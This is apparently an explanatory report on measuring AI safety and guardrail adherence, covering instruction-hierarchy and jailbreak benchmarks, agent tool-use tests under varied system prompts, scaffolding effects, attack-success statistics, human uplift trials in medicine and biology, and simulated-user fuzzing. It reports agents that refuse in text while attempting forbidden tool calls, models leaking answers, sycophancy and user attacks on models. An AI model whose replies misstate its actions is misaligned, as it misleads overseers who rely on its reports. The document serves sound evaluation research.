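The gap between GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 is 6 points with cooperative users and 44 with users who openly ask for a violation. A test with only cooperative messages would have missed most of this difference. Gemini did slightly worse when users simply asked than when they used tricks. The two sets contain different cases, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that testing a model against tricks can't replace testing it against plain requests.

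*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's RealGuardrails results for a newer model, GPT-5-Mini, which passed 82% of handwritten cases and 88% of distractors. Further training on conversations in which a user's instructions conflict with more trusted ones raised these scores to 89% and 95%. If the two teams graded the same way, models have improved greatly on the distractors since GPT-4o, but less on the handwritten cases. The extra training also lowered a measure of how much users like the model's replies from 0.46 to 0.40.

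Guo and colleagues also ran an internal test similar to the tutor example. The system prompt contains the answer to a mathematics problem, the user tries to get it, and the model passes if it gives only hints. GPT-5-Mini passed 96% of the time, and 99% after the extra training. However, even a hint can reveal much of the solution. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a student who asks a tutor to solve x² + 2x + 1 = 0. In the reply that it presents as correct, the tutor factors the equation into (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and asks which value of x makes this zero. Some teachers would say that this reply does the student's work.

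Newer models still have trouble with complicated policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) tests how well models read a policy and apply its rules. Nearly all did worse when the rules had exceptions and conditions, and worse still when the whole framework was unfamiliar. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, averaged 54.2% on the main measure. Smaller moderation models did much better when they could check one rule at a time, so operators with long policies may get better results by splitting them up.

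### Testing a change of system prompt

A written test can also hold the users' messages fixed and vary the operator's side. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) does this with agents, which are models that can act through software tools. Its GAP benchmark gives six models mock tools in six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and infrastructure. Each domain has seven scenarios in which the user requests data that the agent must not retrieve. The user asks plainly in two of them and uses some form of manipulation in the other five.

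Every scenario ran under three system prompts. The neutral one describes the agent's role and tools. The other two each add a paragraph to it, either telling the agent to check that an action is authorized before calling a tool or urging it to call tools proactively. With repetitions and other variations, the experiment produced 17,420 usable runs. A program checked each run for forbidden tool calls, so the main results don't depend on a judge model. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent attempted no forbidden calls.

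| Model | Neutral | Safety paragraph | Tool-use paragraph | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| **GLM-4.7** | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

Changing the wording of the prompt moved the score by 21 to 57 percentage points. Those figures compare the best and worst of three prompts, which may be a larger change than most operators would make by accident. But if an app update left out the safety paragraph, the score would fall by 15 points for Claude and 42 for GPT-5.2, even with the same users. None of these percentages estimates either safety rate, since every scenario in the table asks for forbidden data, but they show how much a safety result can depend on a paragraph the operator can edit.

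Cartagena and Teixeira mainly studied whether agents do what their replies suggest. All six models sometimes refused a request in text but attempted the forbidden tool call in the same run, so a grader who read only the replies would have passed those runs. With the tool-use paragraph, GPT-5.2 gave 266 text refusals that contained no personal data, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it also attempted a forbidden call. The figure for Claude was 7%. Even with the safety paragraph, the six models produced 219 runs with both a refusal and a forbidden call, nearly half of them in the legal scenarios.

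Claude's lead over the other models is harder to interpret. Under the neutral prompt, it called no tools in 74% of runs. Cartagena and Teixeira compared only the runs with at least one tool call, and found that all six models avoided forbidden calls in just 11% to 24% of them. They conclude that Claude's advantage comes mostly from avoiding tools. This seems to undervalue Claude's behavior somewhat, because calling no tools is often the right response to a request for forbidden data, and the comparison excludes those runs. A drug trial that compared only the patients who stayed on the drug would have the same flaw. Avoiding tools can also be a fault when a request is legitimate, but the 12 further scenarios with legitimate requests checked only whether agents overstepped. Agents triggered the check for forbidden calls in 3.8% of those runs overall, and DeepSeek did so in 14.2% of its runs.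 In one case, DeepSeek retrieved an entire configuration file when it needed a single setting.

DeepSeek's other odd result has no good explanation. Told to use tools proactively, it used about half as many, and its score went up.

The experiment also tested software that blocked forbidden calls. The study did not detect a drop in how often agents attempted these calls. But under the neutral prompt, the share of runs in which a forbidden call led to personal data in the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. An evaluator therefore has to decide whether the estimand counts attempted violations or the resulting harm.

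### Testing a change of scaffold

Operators often put a model inside a scaffold, which is software that controls what the model receives and what happens to its output. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared direct access with three scaffolds. One has the model reason and act in steps, one passes its work to other agents for criticism, and one, map-reduce, splits a task into pieces and sends each to the model in a separate call. The main study covered six models and 62,808 observations on benchmarks for properties such as bias and truthfulness. Gringras registered the analysis in advance and hid from the assessors which configuration had produced each answer.

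The step-by-step scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by only 0.7 percentage points, and the critics lowered it by only 0.6. Map-reduce lowered it by an average of 7.3 points, or about one additional failure in every 14 questions.

Much of that loss came from a change in question format. The benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce dropped the answer options when it split them up, so the model was answering open questions instead. Passing the options along recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. In a separate experiment with five models, changing the same questions from multiple choice to open answers moved safety scores by 5 to 20 points, more than any scaffold did. Gringras gives the example of a model that scores 83% safe on a bias benchmark with answer options and 99% without them. Chatbot users don't normally provide answer options, so the multiple-choice score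 is a poor guide to how the model will treat them.

Gringras attributes the rest of the loss partly to real changes in the model's behaviour, though the estimate for that part ranges from 11% to 60%. The same kind of scaffold could do real damage in a tutoring app. If the company splits a worksheet into ten problems and sends each to a separate copy of the model without the instruction to give only hints, the copies will solve the problems, and a test of the original prompt would not detect this.

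Averages across models can also hide large differences between them. On sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, all three scaffolds helped slightly on average. But under map-reduce, Claude Opus got 16.8 points worse and Llama got 18.8 points better. Gringras recommends testing each model in each configuration, which seems right. However, he built his test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, and lists this among the study's limitations.

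Added documents can similarly affect a guardrail that is itself a model labeling messages as safe or unsafe. Many products look up documents and paste them into the conversation. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding documents changed the guardrail's label for about 11% of user messages and 8% of model outputs. Tests on messages alone therefore don't measure how a guardrail performs in these products.

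### Attack success rates

Tests with adversarial messages usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as having produced forbidden output. This rate can't estimate the full-adherence rate, which excludes attackers by definition. It also differs from the observed-use rate, which includes only as many attackers as there are in real use, with the methods and persistence they actually have.

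Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often can't compare attack success rates. The rate is normally the share of goals met, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, rather than the share of attacks that succeed. A researcher may count a goal as met if any of many attempts succeeds. In a published comparison that they re-examined, one attack method had a success rate of 89% with 392 responses allowed per goal, while the other had a rate of 31% with one response allowed. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%.

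Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and gave each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times, without any attack method. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In the original study, the best of the 17 attack methods reached 88% on the same model, and many others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, but much of these methods' apparent power seems to have come from repeated attempts.

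The tutor's adversarial students show why this matters for the observed-use rate. Model B gave solutions to 30% of them. If each student made ten independent attempts, each attempt had about a 3.5% chance of success. With a hundred attempts each, about 97% of students would get a solution from the same model. An evaluator therefore needs to know how long real students keep trying, which the written test can't measure.

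In OpenAI's own tests, Guo and colleagues had people attack GPT-5-Mini, which withstood them on 63.8% of tasks. Wizwand's *Instruction Hierarchy Robustness on Human Red-teaming IH-Challenge*, an online compilation of the results, lists the attackers' success rate as 36.2% per task but 1.5% per attempt, with about 33 attempts per task. For the retrained model, the rates are 11.7% per task and 0.4% per attempt, with about 52 attempts per task. Because attackers tried more often against the retrained model, the per-task figures probably understate the improvement.

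The choice of requests also affects the safety score. Some of the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were plainly fine to answer. A model gets a worse safety score for answering the harmless requests.

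Finally, the judge makes mistakes. For a single attempt per goal, the expected result is

**Measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)**

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

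The same formula applies to any graded test, and grader errors distort the results most when violations are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of the tutor's violations and wrongly flags 5% of its acceptable replies. Model B's observed-use rate of 2.32% would then appear to be about 7%, and most of the flagged replies would be acceptable hints. Agreement of 94%, as in RealGuardrails, is enough to distinguish a model that passes half its cases from one that passes 80%, but it is far too low for measuring a violation rate of 0.5% unless someone checks the flagged replies by hand or corrects for the grader's errors.

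### How often each message occurs

Written tests are useful because they can give two versions of a tutor exactly the same messages. If a tutor gives away more solutions on those messages after an edit to its prompt, over enough repetitions to average out chance, the edit is the cause. Anyone with the messages, the settings and the grader can check the result. The evaluator can also include a situation that comes up once in ten thousand conversations, which a sample of real traffic would probably miss.

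Written test messages don't show how often real users send similar ones. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on the share of cases passed or failed. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguished between more and less severe harm. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by how often such requests occur in real conversations. They illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku and frequencies from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

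Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Self-harm requests made up 0.05% of real queries and hateful ones 0.14%, which works out to about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful ones per 100,000 queries. For the other two categories, the published results don't follow from the published inputs. The published rates of unrefused requests are 1.15% of queries for violence and extremism and 0.12% for sexual content, but multiplying the inputs gives about 0.15% and 0.90%, which reverses their order. The corrected figures still support weighting refusal rates by how often people make each kind of request. The model refused sexual requests more reliably than violent ones but let through about six times as many, because people asked for sexual content much more often.

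In the formula at the start of this section, weighting replaces w(d) with a real frequency but leaves v(d) as the violation rate on messages written for a test. If those messages are blunter than real ones, or if the model detects that it is being tested, v(d) is wrong regardless of the weighting. A refusal rate also doesn't measure what people do with the answers. In medicine, benchmark scores have not predicted how patients fared with the same models.

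When the user's messages are written in advance, a test also misses any deviation that the model would provoke or prevent. A student scripted to demand the answer in her fourth message does so no matter how good the model's first three hints were.

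## Trials with human participants

A trial with human participants replaces the scripted student with real students, who decide what to type after each hint and what to do with the reply. In a randomized trial, researchers randomly assign participants to use the model or an alternative, such as a textbook or a search engine. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so a large enough difference at the end is evidence that the model caused it. AI researchers often call these human uplift studies, because many measure how much a model improves people's performance, including at harmful tasks.

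A trial can also measure what happens after the conversation, such as how many students copy a solution into their homework.

### Three analyses of the same trial

In an example with invented numbers, the company offers its tutor to 1,000 randomly chosen students and gives another 1,000 a textbook. In the tutor group, 250 students never open the tutor. In the textbook group, 50 students use it through a friend's account. Teachers then count the students in each group who hand in a copied solution.

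| | Used the tutor | Didn't use it | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tutor group** | 220 of 750 copied (29.3%) | 20 of 250 copied (8.0%) | 240 of 1,000 copied (24%) |
| **Textbook group** | 20 of 50 copied (40.0%) | 160 of 950 copied (16.8%) | 180 of 1,000 copied (18%) |

An intention-to-treat analysis compares the whole groups, regardless of what the students did. The difference is 24% − 18%, or 6 percentage points. This is the effect of offering students the tutor, and it corresponds to ICH's treatment-policy strategy.

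A per-protocol analysis keeps only the participants who followed their assignment, here the 750 students who used the tutor when offered it and the 950 who stayed with the textbook. The difference is now 29.3% − 16.8%, or 12.5 points. *Estimating the Complier Average Causal Effect in Randomised Controlled Trials with Non-Compliance* (Papazoglou, Waddingham and Young, 2025) explains that such exclusions lose the benefit of randomization. In this example, students who don't care for the tutor rarely copy anything. The analysis drops them from the tutor group but keeps similar students in the textbook group, so the tutor looks worse than it is.

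The complier average causal effect, or CACE, is the effect on compliers, the students who would use the tutor if the company offered it and would not use it otherwise. It equals the intention-to-treat effect divided by the difference in uptake:

**CACE = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[U | Z = 1] − E[U | Z = 0])**

Here Z is 1 for the tutor group and 0 for the textbook group, U is 1 for a student who uses the tutor, and Y is 1 for a student who copies. In the example, dividing 6 points by 0.75 − 0.05 gives about 8.6 points.

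The division works because assignment doesn't change whether some students use the tutor. About 5% use it in either group and 25% use it in neither, so the whole 6 points must come from the other 70%. The counts in the table give the same result. Random assignment should put about 50 determined users in the tutor group as well, 20 of whom copy. Removing them from the tutor group's 750 users leaves 700 compliers, of whom 200 copy, or 28.6%. Removing the 250 uninterested students from the textbook group's 950 non-users also leaves 700 compliers, of whom 140 copy, or 20%, which is again a difference of 8.6 points.

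This calculation needs several assumptions besides random assignment. The offer must change how many students use the tutor, or the formula would divide by zero. No student may be someone who would use the tutor if given the textbook but not if offered the tutor. The offer must affect copying only through use of the tutor. This would be false if students who never opened the tutor put off their homework because they knew it was there. Finally, one student's assignment must not affect another student's outcome. That is doubtful in a school, where a student can get a solution from the tutor and pass it to a friend in the textbook group.

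The formula also assumes that participants comply fully or not at all. In simulated trials, Papazoglou and colleagues found that it gave unbiased results when this was true. When some participants complied partially, either the formula or the per-protocol analysis could be less biased, depending on who failed to comply. They based the simulations on a trial of a breathing machine for pregnant women with sleep apnoea. The machine lowered blood pressure by 2.2 points in the intention-to-treat analysis and by 3.2 in the per-protocol analysis. About a third of the women complied, so the formula would divide 2.2 by 0.33 to give 6.7, but this assumes that women who used the machine less than prescribed got no benefit.

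These three figures are differences between groups, not full-adherence rates. "Compliance" in a trial also usually means using the assigned product in any way, so a student who opens the tutor and demands answers for an hour counts as a complier. The company could count only intended use as compliance, but then the CACE formula would no longer apply, because the tutor also affects students who nag it for answers. The tutor group's conversations do give an observed-use rate for the trial's own participants.

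*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines, recommends intention-to-treat as the main analysis and CACE as a check on it. It also advises researchers to decide in advance what counts as compliance, such as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks, and to measure it with activity logs. No one has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves trials.

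### A trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine that they were ill. Three doctors had written ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. In one, a 20-year-old student at the cinema with friends suddenly gets a very severe headache. Participants had to choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.

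Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants were randomly assigned to a group that could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally used at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS's. Each group supplied 600 responses, with no more than two from any person.

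Bean and colleagues also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each stage.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model alone names a relevant condition** | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| **A relevant condition comes up in the conversation with a user** | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| **The user names a relevant condition** | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

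On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in an average of 94.9% of cases. In conversations with users, a relevant condition came up only about 69% of the time, and at most half that share of users named one in their final answer. So in at least a third of all conversations, a relevant condition came up but the user left it out. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people with a chatbot.

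Part of the drop may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so a longer answer was more likely to count. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models listed more conditions when tested alone, the scoring favored them. But this can't explain why participants did worse than the control group, because both groups answered the same questions in the same form.

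The gap was smaller for choosing a course of action. The models alone chose correctly 56.3% of the time on average, while participants with a chatbot did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their condition was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it.

These are essentially intention-to-treat results. Everyone in the chatbot groups had to send the model at least one message, and a few people in the control group used a chatbot on their own initiative. Bean and colleagues therefore interpret the results as the effect of telling people to use a chatbot. A CACE would hardly change the finding on courses of action, because a difference close to zero stays close to zero after the division.

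After assignment, 101 people dropped out, in similar numbers from each group. The researchers also replaced 98 people because a technical fault stopped the models from replying. Replacing them was sensible in a study of medical advice, but a company estimating its own observed-use rate would want to know what people do when the chatbot stops replying.

### User deviation or model error?

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly selected conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

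Whether this counts as user deviation depends on what the operator intended. If a medical chatbot is meant for people who can describe their symptoms as a doctor would, the user with gallstones deviated. But patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors ask questions. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) attributes the trial's results to the models' failure to ask, arguing that they had the knowledge to do so but not the objective. This explanation seems right for a chatbot intended for the public. An operator could define adherence as answering the chatbot's questions honestly, in which case failing to ask would be the model's error.

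Two conversations about bleeding around the brain show how hard it can be to tell whether the user or the model caused a bad answer. Both users told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care, which Bean and colleagues describe as an extreme case of inconsistent answers to similar messages. Only the second user had mentioned an important fact, that the headache came on suddenly. But the first user's symptoms also fit meningitis, which was on the doctors' list for this scenario, so the omission doesn't excuse the model's advice.

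Other failures have a clearer source. In one conversation, a model gave a user in the UK part of an American phone number and told them to call the Australian emergency number. In two others, the model first answered correctly but added wrong suggestions when the user gave more detail. One user apparently held back information on purpose to check the model's suggestions against it later.

The second loss, between the conversation and the final answer, also has more than one cause. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were correct. Of the conditions users named, 38.7% were correct, so users chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. A wrong answer can mean that the user ignored clear advice, and so failed to act on the output as the operator assumed, or that the user had little basis for choosing between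 two suggestions and picked the wrong one.

A further trial could measure how much the missing questions matter by randomly giving some participants a chatbot that asks about the location, severity and onset of every symptom before offering advice. If relevant conditions then came up nearly as often as when the model received the whole scenario, most of the first loss would come from a fault in the product.

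### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used question set based on medical licensing exams. The models nearly always scored higher on these questions than people using the same models did in the scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer in the matching scenario. Exam scores also did little to predict which scenarios users would find difficult.

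That lack of correlation is weaker evidence than the gap between users and models. Only six exam questions were about tinnitus and only ten about bleeding around the brain, so luck had a large effect on some scores, and noisy scores can hide a real correlation. But noise would not make users do so much worse than the models in nearly every scenario.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to play a patient without medical knowledge. It held 300 conversations with the three models, ten for each combination of model and scenario. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than people did. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose incorrectly.

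The simulated patients also did not have trouble with the same scenarios as people. For courses of action with GPT-4o, people scored about 3 points higher on scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. The slopes for the other two models were similar or smaller and could have been zero. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. These estimates are imprecise, with ten scenarios per model, and they apply to one simple way of simulating a patient. They are still a good reason to compare any simulated user with real people before relying on it.

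### Trials with newer models

Participants in this trial used the chatbots between August and October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical exams but say it is unclear whether people using them would benefit. Since the biggest losses occurred in the exchange between the model and the user, better medical knowledge alone may not help much, though asking users better questions might.

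*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a more recent trial with real patients, who used a chatbot called PreA before they saw a specialist. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use it alone, use it with help from staff or not use it. They froze the chatbot before the first patient enrolled, so the version didn't change during the trial. The main outcomes were consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. These can show whether PreA is useful, but a safety evaluator would also need to know how often it missed something serious.

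*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares misuse trials related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one computer-based study, 57 beginners with models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 answered biology questions about four times as accurately as beginners without them. A trial of practical work with models from the same period gave a very different result.

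### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All 153 participants could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

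| Outcome | Participants analysed | With AI | Internet only | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Three core tasks (primary endpoint)** | All 153 | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| **Cell-culture task** | All 153 | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| **Cell-culture task** | 128 who adhered | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

P is the probability of seeing at least this large an advantage for the AI group if AI made no difference. At the usual threshold of 0.05, AI significantly improved success on the cell-culture task only in the per-protocol analysis.

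Adherence in this trial mainly meant attendance. Participants had to attend at least 35 of the 39 four-hour sessions, unless they finished every task early. They also had to use the trial's resources at least once, but a single web search was enough, so a member of the AI group could adhere without ever asking a model anything. Use in that group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the pieces of words that models process. The per-protocol result is therefore closer to the effect of having access to AI among people who kept attending, though Hong and colleagues describe it as the effect under ideal adherence.

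The published percentages imply that 53 people in the AI group and 42 in the internet group completed the cell-culture task, compared with 51 and 40 among those who adhered. The AI group had 11 more successes in both analyses. The gap in success rates grew from 13.5 to 17.2 percentage points because the researchers excluded 25 people, 13 from one group and 12 from the other, and only four of them had succeeded.

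Similar attendance doesn't rule out selection bias or show its direction, since different kinds of people may have left each group. The models may have kept struggling beginners going, while those without AI gave up. The remaining AI group would then include more weak participants, and the per-protocol analysis would understate the benefit. If the models instead frustrated weaker participants into leaving, the analysis would overstate it.

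There are other reasons to be cautious about the second P value. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only an improvement. A two-sided test on groups of equal size would double the P value to about 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, and neither result is close to that.

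Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that a false alarm in a misuse trial does less harm than overlooking a model that makes a catastrophe possible. They keep the significance threshold at 0.05 and warn that strict corrections for testing several outcomes can hide real risks. The two positions suit different uses of the evidence. A researcher claiming that AI teaches laboratory skills should meet the stricter standard, but a company deciding whether to strengthen its safeguards may reasonably act on weaker evidence.

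Someone assessing misuse might have another reason to want the per-protocol result: the full analysis includes people who left, and the assessor wants to know what persistent people can achieve. A person who planned to cause harm would probably not give up after two weeks because the sessions were inconvenient. The 128 participants adhered to the trial's schedule rather than to any operator's intended use, and outside a trial that kind of persistence would make an adversarial user more dangerous.

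Even so, the per-protocol figure isn't a worst case, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as one. Its participants were beginners working alone, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), researchers who run such trials often find that participants use AI less than expected. Most of those interviewed thought that participants in a test of maximum capability should have training or experience with AI. Everyone in the Active Site trial had four hours of general training first. More training would make a trial more like skilled misuse and less like what an ordinary beginner would do, so the evaluator should define the estimand before choosing the amount of training.

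The primary endpoint has a different weakness. Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the three core tasks. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both AI cutting the success rate by three quarters and AI more than doubling it. Before the trial, the researchers assumed success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

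Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that researchers test whether an effect is small enough to be safe instead of reporting "no significant difference." Their example of an effect large enough to matter is a fivefold increase in success. By that standard, an upper limit of 2.62 is reassuring, but it would not reassure someone who thinks that doubling the number of capable people would be too much.

### When the control group uses AI

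The control group shows what would happen without the model, but people who don't use AI are increasingly hard to find. In the tutor trial, 5% of the textbook group used the tutor. If 40% had done so, the difference in uptake would have been 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35, and an effect of 8.6 points on compliers would have produced an intention-to-treat difference of only 3 points. To measure a difference half as large with the same relative precision, the company would have needed roughly four times as many students.

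Active Site blocked AI tools on participants' devices and on the laboratory's network. Four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Contamination on this scale is a minor problem, because counting those four and everyone in the AI group as full users would raise the cell-culture difference only from 13.5 to about 14.3 points.

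Bean and colleagues let their control group use anything, at a time when few search engines put AI summaries above the results. A control group given the same instructions today would see many more of these summaries. Researchers could block them, but they would then be comparing the chatbot with a way of searching that many people have abandoned. A company deciding whether to release a medical chatbot needs to know how people do with what they would otherwise use, which may be another company's chatbot. A government studying the effect of AI as a whole needs a control group that uses no AI.

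*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the same difficulty, based on interviews with 16 people experienced in running such trials. The interviewees also described models changing during a study. In the Active Site trial, for example, participants with AI access received GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The results therefore reflect a changing set of models and don't show how GPT-5 alone would have performed.

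Freezing the model, as the PreA researchers did, makes it clear what the trial measured, but the result may apply to a product that the company no longer offers. The medical-advice trial was published nearly 16 months after its last conversation. Adding new models as they appear, as Active Site did, is reasonable for studying what people can do with the best AI available, but a poor choice for an operator who wants to compare two versions of a tutor.

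### Cost, size and ethics

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, according to one of its researchers in a personal post on the website of METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so they can't run a trial like this for each one. The researcher proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that companies apply to every model. This works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after release, which is impossible once anyone can download the model.

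Trials don't have to be so expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. Their trial was cheaper mostly because participants only had to imagine an illness, which takes minutes and needs no laboratory.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest another way to save money, which is to predict the results of future trials from a model's benchmark scores. The medical trial gives some reason to doubt that this would work, because exam scores did not predict which scenarios people would have trouble with. But that finding compares scenarios rather than models, and the trial included only three models, too few to show whether a model with better exam scores generally helps its users more.

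Small trials are particularly poor at measuring rare violations. The trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. If 55 students, half that median, each had one conversation with model B, whose observed-use rate is 2.32%, the company should expect one or two violations. Even if it found none, the true rate could still be about 5%. Trials of this size are better suited to measuring common outcomes, such as choosing the wrong level of medical care, than rare guardrail failures.

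Ethics also limits what a trial can measure. Researchers can't ask people to build a weapon, so they use safer tasks that require similar skills as substitutes. Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that a substitute predicts performance on related tasks, and suggest that it should explain more than 25% of the variation in results on those tasks. That threshold is low, equivalent to a correlation of 0.5. Researchers could also check it only on other tasks that are safe to run, so they wouldn't know how well the substitute predicts performance on the dangerous task.

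Medical trials have a milder version of this problem. Bean and colleagues used imaginary illnesses to protect participants, and they acknowledge that this removed the fear and urgency of being ill. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, found that experiments on whether people follow a chatbot's advice relied largely on what participants said they would do. Someone who says she would go to hospital may well stay at home when it is two in the morning and the pain has eased.

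Participants also have to be told that they are in a trial and, normally, that researchers will record their conversations. A student who knows this may be more patient with the tutor than she would be at home, and a student who would have spent the evening trying to break it might not volunteer. The trial's observed-use rate therefore applies only to volunteers who know they are being watched, and it probably reflects too few deviations of both kinds.

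## Tests with simulated users

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person. The evaluator gives it a background, a writing style and a goal. For example, it might play a tired student who wants the answer to question 4 before midnight. It exchanges messages with the tutor model for several turns, and a grader labels the tutor's replies. Unlike a scripted student, a simulated one responds to the tutor's hints, so it may keep working after a good hint or demand the solution after a useless one.

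Evaluators like this method because they can control how the user deviates. They can make a simulated student more or less impatient, run the conversation for eight turns or eighty, and repeat it a thousand times overnight. They also avoid upsetting or misleading volunteers, or exposing them to bad advice.

Testers can run the same simulated student twice, once with instructions to work from the hints and once with instructions to press for the answer, which is impossible with real traffic. But the results are only as reliable as the simulated student is realistic.

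### How RoleFUZZER works

In fuzzing, software testers run a program on large numbers of generated inputs and look for crashes. *RoleFUZZER* applies this technique to user behaviour. The inputs are simulated users, and the equivalent of a crash is a reply that breaks the rules of the model's role.

The test starts from a role specification, which describes the role and its context and lists a set of principles. The tutor's four principles are academic integrity, confidentiality, keeping to teaching, and respecting differences between students. Each principle has criteria for full adherence, partial deviation and clear breach. For academic integrity, giving hints is full adherence, giving so many that the solution becomes obvious is a partial deviation, and giving the final answer is a clear breach. OpenAI's model tutor, which factored the quadratic equation before asking for its root, would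 probably be a partial deviation.

Four parts then run the test, all of them played by GPT-5-mini.

| Part | What it receives | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | Results so far and a set of example situations | Writes the next student and her goal |
| **Simulated user** | Her character, her goal and the conversation | Writes the student's messages |
| **Consistency monitor** | The same, plus the behaviour the planner wants to see | Checks and labels each message, and steers the next one |
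| **Judge** | The conversation and the tutor's principles | Scores every reply on all four principles |

Only the planner receives the judge's scores, which it uses to choose the next situation. If the simulated user also received them, it could base each message on whatever had come closest to causing a violation, as an automated attacker does, and end up writing things no student would.

A full test, called a campaign, has eight rounds of 30 conversations with up to eight turns each. The planner bases 15% of the conversations directly on the example situations, which for the tutor come from real chatbot conversations. It divides the rest between behaviours it has rarely tested and variations on scenarios that have already caused failures. A variation might make the student more desperate or change her task from calculus to an essay. Variations make up 45% of the first round and 60% of the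 last.

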